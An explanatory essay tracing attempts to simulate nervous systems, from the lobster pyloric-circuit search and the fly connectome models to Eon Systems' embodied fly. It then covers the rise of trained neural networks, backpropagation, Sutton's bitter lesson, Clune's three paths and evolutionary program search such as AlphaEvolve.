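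## 2004 to 2026: simulating real nervous systems without understanding the whole

Neuroscientists have carried out the brute-force proposal almost literally at least once, for a very small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated about 20 million versions of the circuit and picked out those whose output matched recordings from real lobsters. They wanted to know how precisely an animal has to tune its neurons and synapses for such a circuit to work, not to build anything intelligent.

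The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, about once every 1.5 seconds. The first group is the pacemaker. Its bursts silence the other two groups, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition wears off. Prinz and colleagues represented each group by one model neuron and joined the three neurons with seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of the second neuron and six of the third. Four of the synapses could take five different strengths, from zero to overwhelming, and the other three could take six. They ran every combination:

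$$5 \times 5 \times 6 \times 5^4 \times 6^3 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

This took several months on a cluster of 1.2-gigahertz processors.

In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. A stricter test used 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and a circuit passed only if all 15 fell within the normal range for 99 lobsters. The 452,516 circuits that passed were 2.2% of the total, so someone drawing circuits at random would have found one after about 45 tries on average.

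Blind search was this easy because the researchers had solved most of the problem beforehand. They knew from earlier experiments which neurons connect to which. They also took their 16 model neurons from a database of almost 1.7 million, choosing ones that behaved like the real cells in isolation. Testing the parts separately before combining them shortens the search, as Ashby had described.

### Why very different circuits passed

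The circuits that passed had little in common. Each of the 150 combinations of model neurons produced at least one passing circuit, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength on the list, including zero. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on all 15 measurements. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the full range.

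The rhythm depends on how the settings combine, so a change in one setting can make up for a change in another. For example, the second neuron has to rebound before the third. The pacemaker inhibits both through a fast synapse and a slow one, and a strong slow synapse delays the rebound, so the right order is more likely if the slow synapse is weak on the second neuron and strong on the third. Many pairs of strengths satisfy that, and the neurons' own properties can shift the timing further. In many of the other circuits, the researchers saw no obvious explanation for the behaviour, although they had chosen every setting themselves.

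The first successful circuit alone would have provided a working rhythm but no reason to think that lobsters produce it the same way. The full set of successful circuits was more informative. The synapse from the second neuron to the third was stronger than the third-weakest setting in only 0.1% of them, and it is also weak in real lobsters. When using selection to learn about a mechanism, it therefore helps to collect many successes and look for what they share.

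Adding ten more synapses with five possible strengths each would multiply the number of circuits by almost ten million, and the computing would take millions of years instead of several months. Simulating human brains would also raise a moral question. Nobody minds discarding 19.8 million lobster circuits, but simulated human brains that failed a test might be beings whose treatment matters.

### Simulation and emulation

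A search accepts any circuit that passes the test, but a copy has to match one particular animal. The Oxford roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), defines a simulation as a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation as one that also matches the internal causes. The lobster circuits are good simulations of the rhythm, but hardly any of them could be an emulation of a given lobster.

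*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it wasn't there.

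The roadmap argues that someone copying a brain needs little understanding of the whole, and this argument relies on this focus on internal causes. Suppose that the brain binds ideas together by making groups of neurons oscillate in step, and that nobody has discovered this. If the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of them will oscillate too. The programmers don't have to know that the oscillations exist or what they are for.

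But they do have to decide which properties of a neuron to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules that process information down to quantum interactions within molecules. More detailed levels require less understanding but more computing, the same tradeoff that Moravec saw between simulating neurons and writing cleverer programs. In 2007 they asked experts at a workshop which level an emulation would need. Most answers fell between level 4, networks of spiking neurons with changing synapses, and level 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a neuron.

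Simulating a brain at any level above the atoms will work only if the details below that level can be averaged away. Physicists can predict the growth of a laser beam without tracking each atom, but they can't separate large scales from small ones in a turbulent fluid, because small disturbances grow into large ones. The roadmap acknowledges that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence at every scale. Nobody had established the right level in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe it as a central unresolved question.

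The roadmap's argument seems sound within its limits, but until someone finds the right level at which to simulate a brain, anyone copying one has to measure every detail that might matter.

Someone who only wants machine intelligence does not need a perfect copy of an individual. The roadmap describes a "species generic" emulation, which would have the full human range of behaviour and ability to learn but no particular person's memories. Small errors in measuring one person's synapses would then matter less, but errors in the rules by which synapses change would matter more, because a brain without memories has to learn everything it knows.

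### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt to build a brain from detailed parts, in Lausanne in 2005. In 2009 he told an audience that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, containing about 31,000 neurons. The simulated neurons had realistic branches and belonged to many different electrical types.

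The team had no connectome of this tissue, so they placed the neurons according to statistics and inferred about 37 million synapses from where the branches came close enough to touch. The simulated tissue reproduced several activity patterns that experimenters had seen in real slices. But it didn't learn, control a body or perform any task, so it couldn't be tested for intelligence.

In 2013 the European Union made a larger version of this plan, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes. Markram led it, with a proposed budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and aims in 2014, and he lost control of it the following year. His successors concentrated on brain atlases, medical applications and shared computing facilities. The project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without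 a working simulation of a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

Poor management explains some of this. But Markram's team also had to estimate an enormous number of biological details and had few ways to find out which estimates were wrong. Prinz's lobster circuits suggest that even a good match to recorded activity would not have shown that the estimates were right, because many wrong settings can produce the same activity.

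### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Fruit fly researchers had two advantages over Markram. A fly's brain is small enough to map completely, and they can switch chosen neurons on or off in a living fly and watch what it does. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned it into a simulation in about the simplest way possible in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

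They treated all 127,400 neurons as identical. Each one has a voltage $v$, which leaks back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts, and an input $g$, which fades within a few milliseconds:

$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

$T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. It then raises the input of each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

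The synapse counts came from the connectome, and another group's software had predicted from the microscope images which neurons were inhibitory. Earlier studies of flies supplied everything else except the 0.275. The researchers adjusted this constant until sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

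They then activated 106 other types of neuron in the simulation, one type at a time, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did. The model was right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%. Shiu and colleagues recognised this problem and reported their overall accuracy both with and without these 106 types. Experiments agreed with 91% of all 164 predictions that they could check, and with 84% when these types were excluded.

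Their best control was to shuffle the connection strengths at random. Sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron in every run with the real strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones, so the result depended on the fly's own wiring. The model also predicted that one class of taste neuron, previously thought to attract flies to salt, would suppress feeding but would not override a strong taste of sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

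Some of the model's errors may come from what it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real brain, inhibiting one inhibitory neuron can release another neuron to fire, and the model misjudged a cell type that may work this way. It also misjudged a cell that seems to act through neuropeptides, chemical signals that spread beyond a single synapse, which the model omits. The researchers also had to assume that the transmitter glutamate is always inhibitory, although in flies it can be excitatory or inhibitory. When they assumed it was excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation.

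A very crude theory of the parts was thus enough to reproduce a short path from taste to movement. This gives some support to the roadmap's claim, since the researchers did not program in how feeding works. But feeding and the other behaviour they tested, cleaning the antennae, are close to reflexes. The model cannot change with experience and does not include hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way every time, apart from random variation in the input.

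### Training what the microscope cannot measure

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, and used training to fill in the unmeasured properties of its neurons. The network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, with wiring taken from connectome data. Training determined the speed and resting level of each type of neuron, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. Because all neurons of a type shared the same values, there were only 734 unknown numbers.

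Even 734 unknown numbers are far too many for a search like the one on the lobster circuit. With five possible values for each, there would be about $10^{513}$ combinations, while Bremermann's planet-sized computer could run only $10^{93}$ trials. The researchers used gradient descent instead. They showed the network film clips, had a second, smaller network estimate the motion in each clip from the activity of the simulated neurons, and adjusted the unknown numbers to reduce the error in those estimates. They did not use recordings from a fly's neurons for training.

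They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with measurements from 26 published experiments. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 types where the answer was known. They also identified the two families of neurons that respond to the direction of motion. Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the right wiring but random values, the networks still predicted the preference for brightening or darkening, but they predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Networks that knew only which types connect to which, without the connections of individual neurons, predicted the recordings poorly even after training.

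As with the lobster circuits, some networks performed well even though their neurons behaved differently from the real ones. One type of neuron prefers upward motion in real flies, but in some of the 50 networks it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The average errors on the training task were 5.297 for the correct group, 5.316 for the reversed group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. Because the reversed networks were only about 0.4% worse at the task, selecting networks by score would have kept many of them. A single recording from that type of neuron would have ruled them out and corrected the predictions for two other types that feed into it.

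Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when this method should work, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the wiring of the first, but not its parameter values, and trained it on the same task. When each neuron had only 10% of its possible connections, the typical correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38. Also giving the second network the approximate connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. The result for sparse networks is encouraging, because real brains are sparsely connected.

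Unlike the roadmap's version of copying, this method required the researchers to know what the circuit was for. Decades of experiments had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, so they could choose a suitable task. Nobody can specify the task so exactly for most of the human cortex, so anyone copying it this way would need the same theory that the designers of CAM-Brain's modules lacked.

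### A simulated body

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. The brain was mainly the model by Shiu, who had become an engineer at the company, with the network by Lappalainen's group added for vision. The body was an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed signals in both directions between the brain and the body.

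The brain controlled the legs indirectly, through slightly modified versions of controllers that other researchers had trained to walk by imitating real flies. A few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain set the speed and direction or started a behaviour such as cleaning. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these few would affect the body. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The company called the visual signals "decorative" because they had little effect on what the fly did. It also warned that its results don't prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

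Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a lifelike walk can prove little. They connected the same kind of simulated fly body to the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They linked the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching recordings of real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though a real fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

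The worm's brain contributed nothing specific to worms or flies. According to Brunton and colleagues, a network with random connections could have worked equally well, because all the learning happened in the artificial network between the brain and the legs. They concluded that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it inside, which is the difference between simulation and emulation.

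Eon's fly is somewhat different, since its engineers used the brain of the right species and chose command neurons that biologists had already linked to each behaviour. But the same control applies. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual-system networks, says that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu had run such a control on the brain alone by shuffling its connections, but the company's account of the embodied fly doesn't report one. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was not a full copy.

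### The male fly and the video games

Eon's engineers needed ready-made controllers partly because the female connectome covers only the brain. The nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord, controls a fly's legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Software traced most of the neurons, but checking and correcting the result took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

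Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of the simulated fly brain playing computer games. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) describes one in which a program converts each frame of the shooting game Doom into signals for about 4,000 visual neurons, then converts the resulting activity into turns, steps and shots. Whenever the player takes damage, the program stimulates two neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that helps flies learn from punishment. After thousands of rounds, the simulated fly still couldn't survive in the game. In another video, the simulated brain controlled Super Mario, who jumped and repeatedly ran into a wall.

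The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked for the source code behind these videos. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, he found that most of those he could check did not run a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The fly in the title, which seemed to hit targets in time to music, had trained on a single track and failed on others. It made little use of what it saw, so it had more or less memorised the track.

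Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the digital sphinx, or used gradient descent to change the strengths of the connectome's own connections. Mineault argues that the connectome is irrelevant in both cases. Training that can adjust enough parameters can find a way to play the game whatever wiring it starts with, so the score shows how good the training was.

The Doom fly avoids this objection, since its creator tried to make it learn as a fly does, but a connectome doesn't contain everything needed to simulate that learning. It shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It leaves out the strength and delay of each synapse, the electrical properties of each neuron, and the rule by which dopamine changes a synapse. The programmer has to supply that rule, and if it is wrong, the fly won't learn anything from thousands of rounds of punishment.

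Mineault still considers the nerve cord a potentially important addition, because it lets researchers connect the brain to a simulated body through the fly's own circuits. He also points out that flies are a favourable case, because their brains are wired very similarly from one individual to the next and the wiring largely determines what a circuit does. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning. A method that works on a fly may therefore fail on a mouse, even with an equally good map.

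### What nobody has measured

Progress since the 2008 roadmap has been uneven. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recording has also improved about a hundredfold, but no method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even the worm's.

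The recordings have to supply what the maps leave out. The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly they influence each other. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can change how whole groups of neurons respond, but most models omit them. Most whole-brain models also omit the rules for learning. Cells other than neurons and direct electrical connections between neurons may also matter.

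Ideally, researchers would record a brain's activity and then map the wiring of the same brain. Such datasets are very rare. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes one that covers about a cubic millimetre. A whole mouse brain is several hundred cubic millimetres, and a human brain is more than a million.

Even matched recordings may not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passively watching a brain often can't determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce similar activity, as they did in the 452,516 lobster circuits that passed one test. They recommend switching neurons on and off and checking whether the model responds as the animal does. Wrong models that produce similar normal activity will often respond differently to this interference. Experimenters can do this systematically in worms and flies, but not in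 living people.

Mapping a human connectome alone is far beyond current methods. At $100 per neuron, mapping all 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Correcting the map at the rate achieved for the male fly would take about 23 million years of human labour. Both figures are probably too low, because human neurons are much larger than a fly's and have more connections. For a mouse, with about 70 million neurons, the same calculation gives $7 billion and 18,000 years of labour. A government could conceivably pay for that if the software improved somewhat.

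### Computing is no longer the main shortage

The hardware is closer to ready. A single graphics processor, the kind of chip AI companies use for training, can simulate a whole insect nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe test simulations, run on large clusters of these chips, that approach the size of a human brain but use very simple neurons. At this scale, memory and communication between chips limit the simulation more than the speed of arithmetic does.

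One or two modern chips can supply the $10^{14}$ FLOPS estimated earlier for $10^{11}$ simple neurons. But a human brain has around $10^{14}$ synapses. Storing where each one leads and how strong it is takes 800 terabytes at eight bytes per synapse, enough to fill the memory of several thousand chips. A mouse's synapses might fit on a few dozen. Each time a neuron fires, the computer also has to look up thousands of synapses and send messages to whichever chips hold the neurons at the other end, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

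More detailed neurons would make all of this harder. An organisation with a large data centre could already run a simulation with as many simple neurons and synapses as a human brain, but it wouldn't know how strong to make each synapse. The brute-force proposal assumes that computing power is scarce and knowledge of the parts is available, but for copying a brain in 2026, nearly the reverse is true.

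One response is to search for the unknown properties by fixing the wiring, trying different settings and keeping those that produce intelligent behavior. The visual-system networks are a small example. For a human brain, each trial would require thousands of chips and perhaps years of simulated childhood. The team would also need a way to use the results to choose the next settings, because blind search over even 734 numbers is hopeless. Gradient descent could do this, as it did for the fly. But if it had to adjust billions of settings, the team would mainly be training a network, and the digital sphinx suggests that the brain's wiring might then contribute very little. The team could test this by training a second network with shuffled connections and comparing the two.

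### Whether copying could come first

Copying brains now looks very unlikely to be the first route to machine intelligence. The most complete attempt as of 2026 is a simulated fly that shows a handful of behaviours with the help of borrowed controllers, while trained networks already do a great deal of skilled intellectual work. Emulating a mouse brain would require an expensive map and measurements that nobody yet knows how to make, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger.

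A sudden fall in the cost of mapping could make it possible to simulate a human brain sooner. The cost per neuron has fallen by a factor of 165 since the worm connectome of the 1980s, but it would have to fall by another factor of 10,000, to about one cent, to bring a human connectome below $1 billion. Much of the recent improvement came from AI that traces neurons in microscope images. Better AI might achieve the remaining reduction, and might also help to infer a synapse's strength from its appearance. But copying the brain would then succeed because another method had already produced very capable machines.

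Yudkowsky's concession that copying a brain would eventually work with enough resources still looks reasonable, and the feeding circuit is modest evidence for it. The fly work also supports part of the capability-first argument, because a working simulation can help people find out how a circuit works. Earlier experiments had identified many of the neurons behind the response to sugar, but Shiu's group also used the model to study the response to water. One at a time, they silenced the 200 simulated neurons that responded most strongly to water, to see which ones the feeding response needed. They then tested six of the predicted neurons in real flies, and silencing five of them made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water.

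An emulated human brain would allow the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale, so it might well lead to a theory of intelligence. But building one would require knowing far more about synapses, neuromodulators and learning than anyone does now. The brute-force proposal took the theory of the brain's parts for granted, and developing that theory has turned out to be a large research programme in itself.

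## 2012 to 2026: trained neural networks and the order of capability and theory

Training an artificial neural network requires no theory of real neurons. Its neurons are far simpler than real ones, and nobody has to check them against an animal. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network of 650,000 of these neurons to label photographs. Training set the final values of all 60 million of its weights. In that year's main image-recognition contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up.

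Within ten years, companies were training language models with hundreds of billions of weights by the same basic method. These models are the closest thing so far to the machine intelligence that the brute-force proposal was meant to produce. Their training also looks a little like the proposal. A network with random weights is a candidate, a measure of its errors is the test, and the developers don't need to know how the finished network will do its job. Developers also try many variants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, analyses 318 runs from the later stage of training alone. The main difference is how training gets from one set of weights to the next.

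### A billion runs or three

Suppose a network has a billion weights, and someone wants to know how a small change in each would affect the error. The obvious method is to run the network once as it is, increase one weight $w_i$ by a small amount $\theta$, run it again, and compare the two errors:

$$\text{effect of } w_i \approx \frac{E(w_i + \theta) - E(w_i)}{\theta}$$

The searcher then restores that weight and goes on to the next. This takes a billion and one runs, and the results are still approximate. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that a very small $\theta$ increases the rounding error and a large one makes the approximation worse.

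Backpropagation calculates how each of the billion weights affects the error, using one run of the network and one pass backwards through the same calculation. In a network with two weights, for example, the input might be 2, the first weight 3 and the second 0.5. The middle neuron outputs $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the last one outputs $6 \times 0.5 = 3$. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is $(3-5)^2 = 4$.

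The calculation now works backwards from the error. Near this point, the error changes by $2 \times (3-5) = -4$ for each unit added to the output. Each unit added to the second weight raises the output by 6, so that weight's effect on the error is $-4 \times 6 = -24$. Each unit added to the middle neuron's value raises the output by 0.5, so that neuron's effect is $-4 \times 0.5 = -2$. Each unit added to the first weight raises the middle neuron's value by 2, so that weight's effect is $-2 \times 2 = -4$. Both weights should go up, and the second has six times the effect of the first.

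The saving comes from reusing the $-2$. If a thousand weights led into the middle neuron instead of one, each would need only one more multiplication, without another run of the network. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing all the effects this way takes less than six times as much arithmetic as running the function once, and typically two to three times as much, however many weights there are. The method needs more memory because the computer must keep the intermediate results for the backward pass.

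If one run takes a second, one training step takes about three seconds with backpropagation and 32 years with the obvious method. A training run of 100,000 steps takes three and a half days with backpropagation and three million years with the obvious method. Measurements on smaller problems agree with the theory. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020) compared the two approaches on functions with up to 20,480 inputs. At the largest size, backward calculation was about 5,000 times faster for a simple sum and about 800 times faster for a more complicated function.

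Training is therefore an extreme case of guided search. Backpropagation can supply a billion numbers instead of a single score because it has access to the whole program and can trace how the error arose. Natural selection cannot trace errors this way because an animal's death does not show which gene was at fault.

Some methods use only scores but combine many of them. An evolution strategy makes many randomly changed copies of a network, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proposes such a method as an alternative to backpropagation for training large models from scratch. It demonstrated the method on a small six-layer network that learned to predict text one character at a time. The best version needed 3.40 bits per byte of unseen text, while gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, needs about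 3 for typical English. The demonstration therefore showed that the method runs, but the resulting model was not competitive.

### Where the test came from

Backpropagation needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, so it cannot use a pass-or-fail test of intelligence. Language models are first trained on a much simpler task. The network reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% reduces the error, even though the network would still almost certainly guess wrong.

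This largely answers leplen's objection that nobody knew which series of problems would reward general intelligence, because human writing turned out to contain one. Its problems range from predicting the next word of a nursery rhyme, which takes little more than memory, to predicting the next line of a mathematical argument, which can require following the argument. This stage of training is also partly copying, since the network learns to imitate what intelligent people wrote, though without any measurement of their brains.

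Later training is closer to trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes everything in the better answers more probable. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026) points out that the simplest version has to find which of more than 100,000 tokens earned the reward. Friedberg's machine had the same problem in 1958, when it rewarded every instruction in a successful program, including those that hadn't helped. The method works better now largely because it starts with a model that sometimes succeeds, and because it averages over very many answers.

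Training still takes large amounts of data and computation. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes laboratories training models on millions of checkable tasks, and says that during training the models learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do. This training can be called "brute force" if the term only means using that much computation, but it isn't brute force in the literal sense of blind search.

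A trained neural network is a simulated brain only in a limited sense. *The Ecosystem Path to AGI* (Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues, 2021) notes that nervous systems originally inspired neural networks, and distinguishes copying a brain from simulating the process that led to it. Trained networks do neither. Their general design resembles a brain's, in that many simple connected units can produce complicated behaviour and store what they learn in the strengths of their connections. But most artificial neurons don't fire in spikes, and nobody has found backpropagation in a brain. Language models also rely on attention, which lets each token draw on information from earlier ones, and engineers did not take it from any known brain circuit.

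### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument that AI researchers should rely on computation instead of their own ideas about thinking. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern he saw in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using much more computation, which has meanwhile become cheap.

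Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In an American government competition in speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The statistical methods relied less on such knowledge and more on computation. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

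This is an argument for pursuing capability before theory, though Sutton did not put it that way. If most of a mind's content is detail about a complicated world, a researcher who waits for a neat theory of that content will wait a long time. The methods that discover the content can still be simple enough to understand, and Sutton wanted people to concentrate on those methods.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Somebody also has to design the network for each kind of problem and collect the examples. Sutton had already mentioned the point about moving objects as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep, so the two disagree partly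 about how much credit a few good ideas deserve.

Later practice partly supported Brooks. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes how language models moved from training on whatever was on the web to training on carefully chosen material. One early step cut 6.1 terabytes of web text to 750 gigabytes by removing text such as repeated passages and cookie notices. Human knowledge about what is worth learning now goes into the training data instead of the program. But Vedder also argues that robotics is following the same path as language, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation, as one would expect from Sutton's lesson.

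The lesson has a gap that neither of them filled. Levin's search is as general as a method can be and can use any amount of computation, but no practical amount makes it useful for building a mind. A method must also improve quickly as computation grows, and finding one that does took decades of research. Backpropagation is such a method, and it came from mathematics.

### Clune's three paths

Two months after Sutton's essay, Clune sorted the ways of building general AI by how much of the work people do. On the manual path, researchers identify the components of intelligence one by one and then combine them. Clune listed nearly sixty possible components, from memory to curiosity, and thought that dozens or hundreds might be necessary. On the "mimic path", neuroscientists reproduce an animal brain as faithfully as they can. Clune thought this path was unlikely to be the fastest, because it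 rules out shortcuts such as replacing a piece of cortex with a simple network that does the same job.

Clune favoured the third path, AI-generating algorithms. He thought that training environments were the hardest of the three things such an algorithm must produce, and that researchers had barely begun to work on them. He argued that optimising directly for a high score on an intelligence test would fail, because the scores would not guide a search that starts from bacteria. He wanted an algorithm to keep inventing new problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current candidates, as evolution does when gazelles make it possible for cheetahs to exist.

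His group had tried this on a small scale with a program called POET, which invented obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. It kept a new course only if at least one robot could partly manage it and the course was not trivial for any of them. It also occasionally tested robots from one course on another. Sometimes a robot trained on another course replaced one that had stopped improving, and then went on to do much better.

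Clune insisted that this was not an "evolutionary approach", because gradient descent could also do the outer search. He guessed that an AI-generating algorithm would reach machine intelligence before the manual path, but was very unsure. He also expected it to produce a complex machine that nobody understood, which people would then have to take apart to learn how intelligence works.

The systems of 2026 combine hand design with training. People designed attention and the learning rules, as on the manual path, but the systems needed only a handful of main components rather than hundreds, and training produced most of the rest. Clune had written that if everything turned out to come from a few basic principles, it would count in favour of AI-generating algorithms. That makes his forecast hard to score, since almost any simple success would confirm it. People still make training environments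 largely by hand. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes developers building copies of websites and office software for training models, and calls the work labour-intensive.

### Evolution gets a better source of mutations

Evolutionary search continued after 2012, and it still works on small problems with very little guidance. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) had networks of 32 neurons balance a pole on a cart. The networks received no score. While a network kept its pole up, it had a chance at each moment of copying itself with slight changes, and it was removed when the pole fell. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants took over the population.

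AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, searched for short programs that could learn to tell two kinds of small images apart. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from mistakes, and all three started empty. Mutations added, removed or altered instructions from a list of about 65 mathematical operations. In each round, the search drew a few programs from the population, copied the best one with a mutation, and discarded the oldest in the population.

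On some tasks, acceptable programs were as rare as one in $10^{12}$. The researchers ran the comparison with random search that Minsky had asked for, and evolution's advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Over many generations, the search rediscovered gradient descent, simple neural networks and several techniques for making training more stable. Its best program classified 84% of the images correctly, against 82% for a standard two-layer network. This is impressive for a search that started with nothing, but it mostly recovered techniques that researchers had understood for decades. It also suggests that gradient descent is natural for a search to find, because programs that contain it learn much faster than those without it.

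Random changes usually break a program, which was the problem Friedberg faced. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used changes generated by language models instead. The system picks a stored program, prompts a model with the program and its score to produce an improved version, runs the result and stores it if it does well. Many of the changes make sense because the models were trained on a great deal of code.

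AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two $4 \times 4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method Volker Strassen published in 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that freed about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and a faster version of a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which shortened that training by 1%. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. A computer can automatically test solutions to all of these problems, but there is no such test for minds.

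The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to programs that write programs. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus code that lets it read and edit files. The agent changes its own code but not the language model's weights, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. It also keeps weaker versions, in case one later leads to a better one. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on one set and from 14% to 31% on another. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody could find such proofs for practical changes, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof requirement with testing.

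By 2026 researchers were also using evolution to adjust the weights of large models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) says that early versions of such methods stayed at around a million weights, and that newer ones compete with reinforcement learning for adjusting language models. As its title indicates, the adjusted models lose abilities they had before. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used an evolution strategy for a goal that ordinary backpropagation could not reach. The score compared a model's answer to a question with its answer when asked separately whether it knew the first answer, and standard training treats the two as unrelated.

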